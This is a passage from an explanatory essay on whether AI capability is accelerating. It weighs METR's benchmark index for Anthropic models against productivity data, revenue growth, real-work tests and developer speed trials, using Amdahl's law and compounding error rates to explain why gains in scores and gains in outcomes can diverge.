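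The ratio also depends on which models are compared. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its later rapid progress was catching up, which is easier than improving on the best existing models. But METR also considered that the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low.

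Anthropic also uses its own version of the index, which hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, describes as drawing on hundreds of mostly internal tests, with too little overlap with the public data for a direct comparison. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

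Even a perfectly accurate ratio of 1.9 would describe only benchmark scores. METR notes that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. The finding is good evidence that scores are rising faster inside Anthropic, but it can't be an independent check on what the scores mean.

### Scores beside outcomes

Whether people get more done is a better measure of progress than exam scores. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

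A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how both can be true. If coding takes up a share *s* of a project and becomes *c* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − s) + s/c)

times as fast. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding itself has become 2.8 times as fast and makes up 36% of the work on a release, the formula gives 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3, which is the 30% increase. The other 64% includes such work as deciding what to build and testing it with users. The match doesn't prove that this is the reason, since some of the extra code may simply be worth less.

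Anthropic's own figures raise the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

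One reader of his analysis pointed out that if coding used to take half of engineers' time and every project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, no coding tool could more than double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means the mix has changed. Engineers may now write code to test ideas they would once have dropped after a discussion, without finding good ideas any more often.

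People's own estimates of their gains are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put the benefit of the latest internal model at about 12 times their normal productivity. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Respondents may also mean different things by a gain. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI, because the gain in *speed* can be much larger. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but without AI they might never have thought it worth building.

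Revenue avoids this problem, since customers have to pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But total revenue can grow faster each year even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, and the other starts with 10% and grows 10 times a year, the total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. The revenue figures show that demand is growing very fast, but the rise in annual growth from 3.2 to 8 times is not by itself evidence that the models are improving faster.

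Models look less capable in direct tests of ordinary work than revenue or the index suggests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. The tasks came from one small organization, and models that fall short of a standard may still be improving quickly towards it. But the results do show that a record index score doesn't mean a model can replace a good employee.

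### Why slow adoption does not refute fast progress

According to Stanford figures cited by Globaia, the share of companies that use AI agents is still in single digits for most business functions. This doesn't show that the models have improved less than their scores suggest, because several things can hold back adoption while ability grows quickly.

To use a model, a company has to connect it to company files, decide who checks the work and who is liable for mistakes, and perhaps reorganize a department. A new model that scores 10 points higher doesn't speed up any of this. Some of the best models are also not for sale, and METR's finding about Anthropic depends partly on models that no customer could have used.

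Usefulness can also lag behind ability because small errors add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps that must all be right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 95% lifts its success rate from 12% to 36%, and raising it to 99% lifts the success rate to 82%. A company that needs four successes out of five would adopt the model only after the second improvement, even though the first halved the error rate per step.

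But adoption would also be slow if the scores overstated what models can do, so the argument removes an objection without providing evidence of fast progress. To separate the two explanations, researchers can measure how much successive models help people who already have access to them and want to use them.

METR has begun to measure how AI affects software developers' speed. In its 2025 trial, as described by IBM, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks from their own projects, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Another METR study, cited by the AI Futures Project, found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they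 might have to work without it.

The change from slower to faster fits with rising scores, but it is much smaller than the growth in METR's time horizon, and differences between the participants may account for some of it. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models, using comparable tasks and programmers, would show whether the benefit to skilled users is growing as quickly as the scores.
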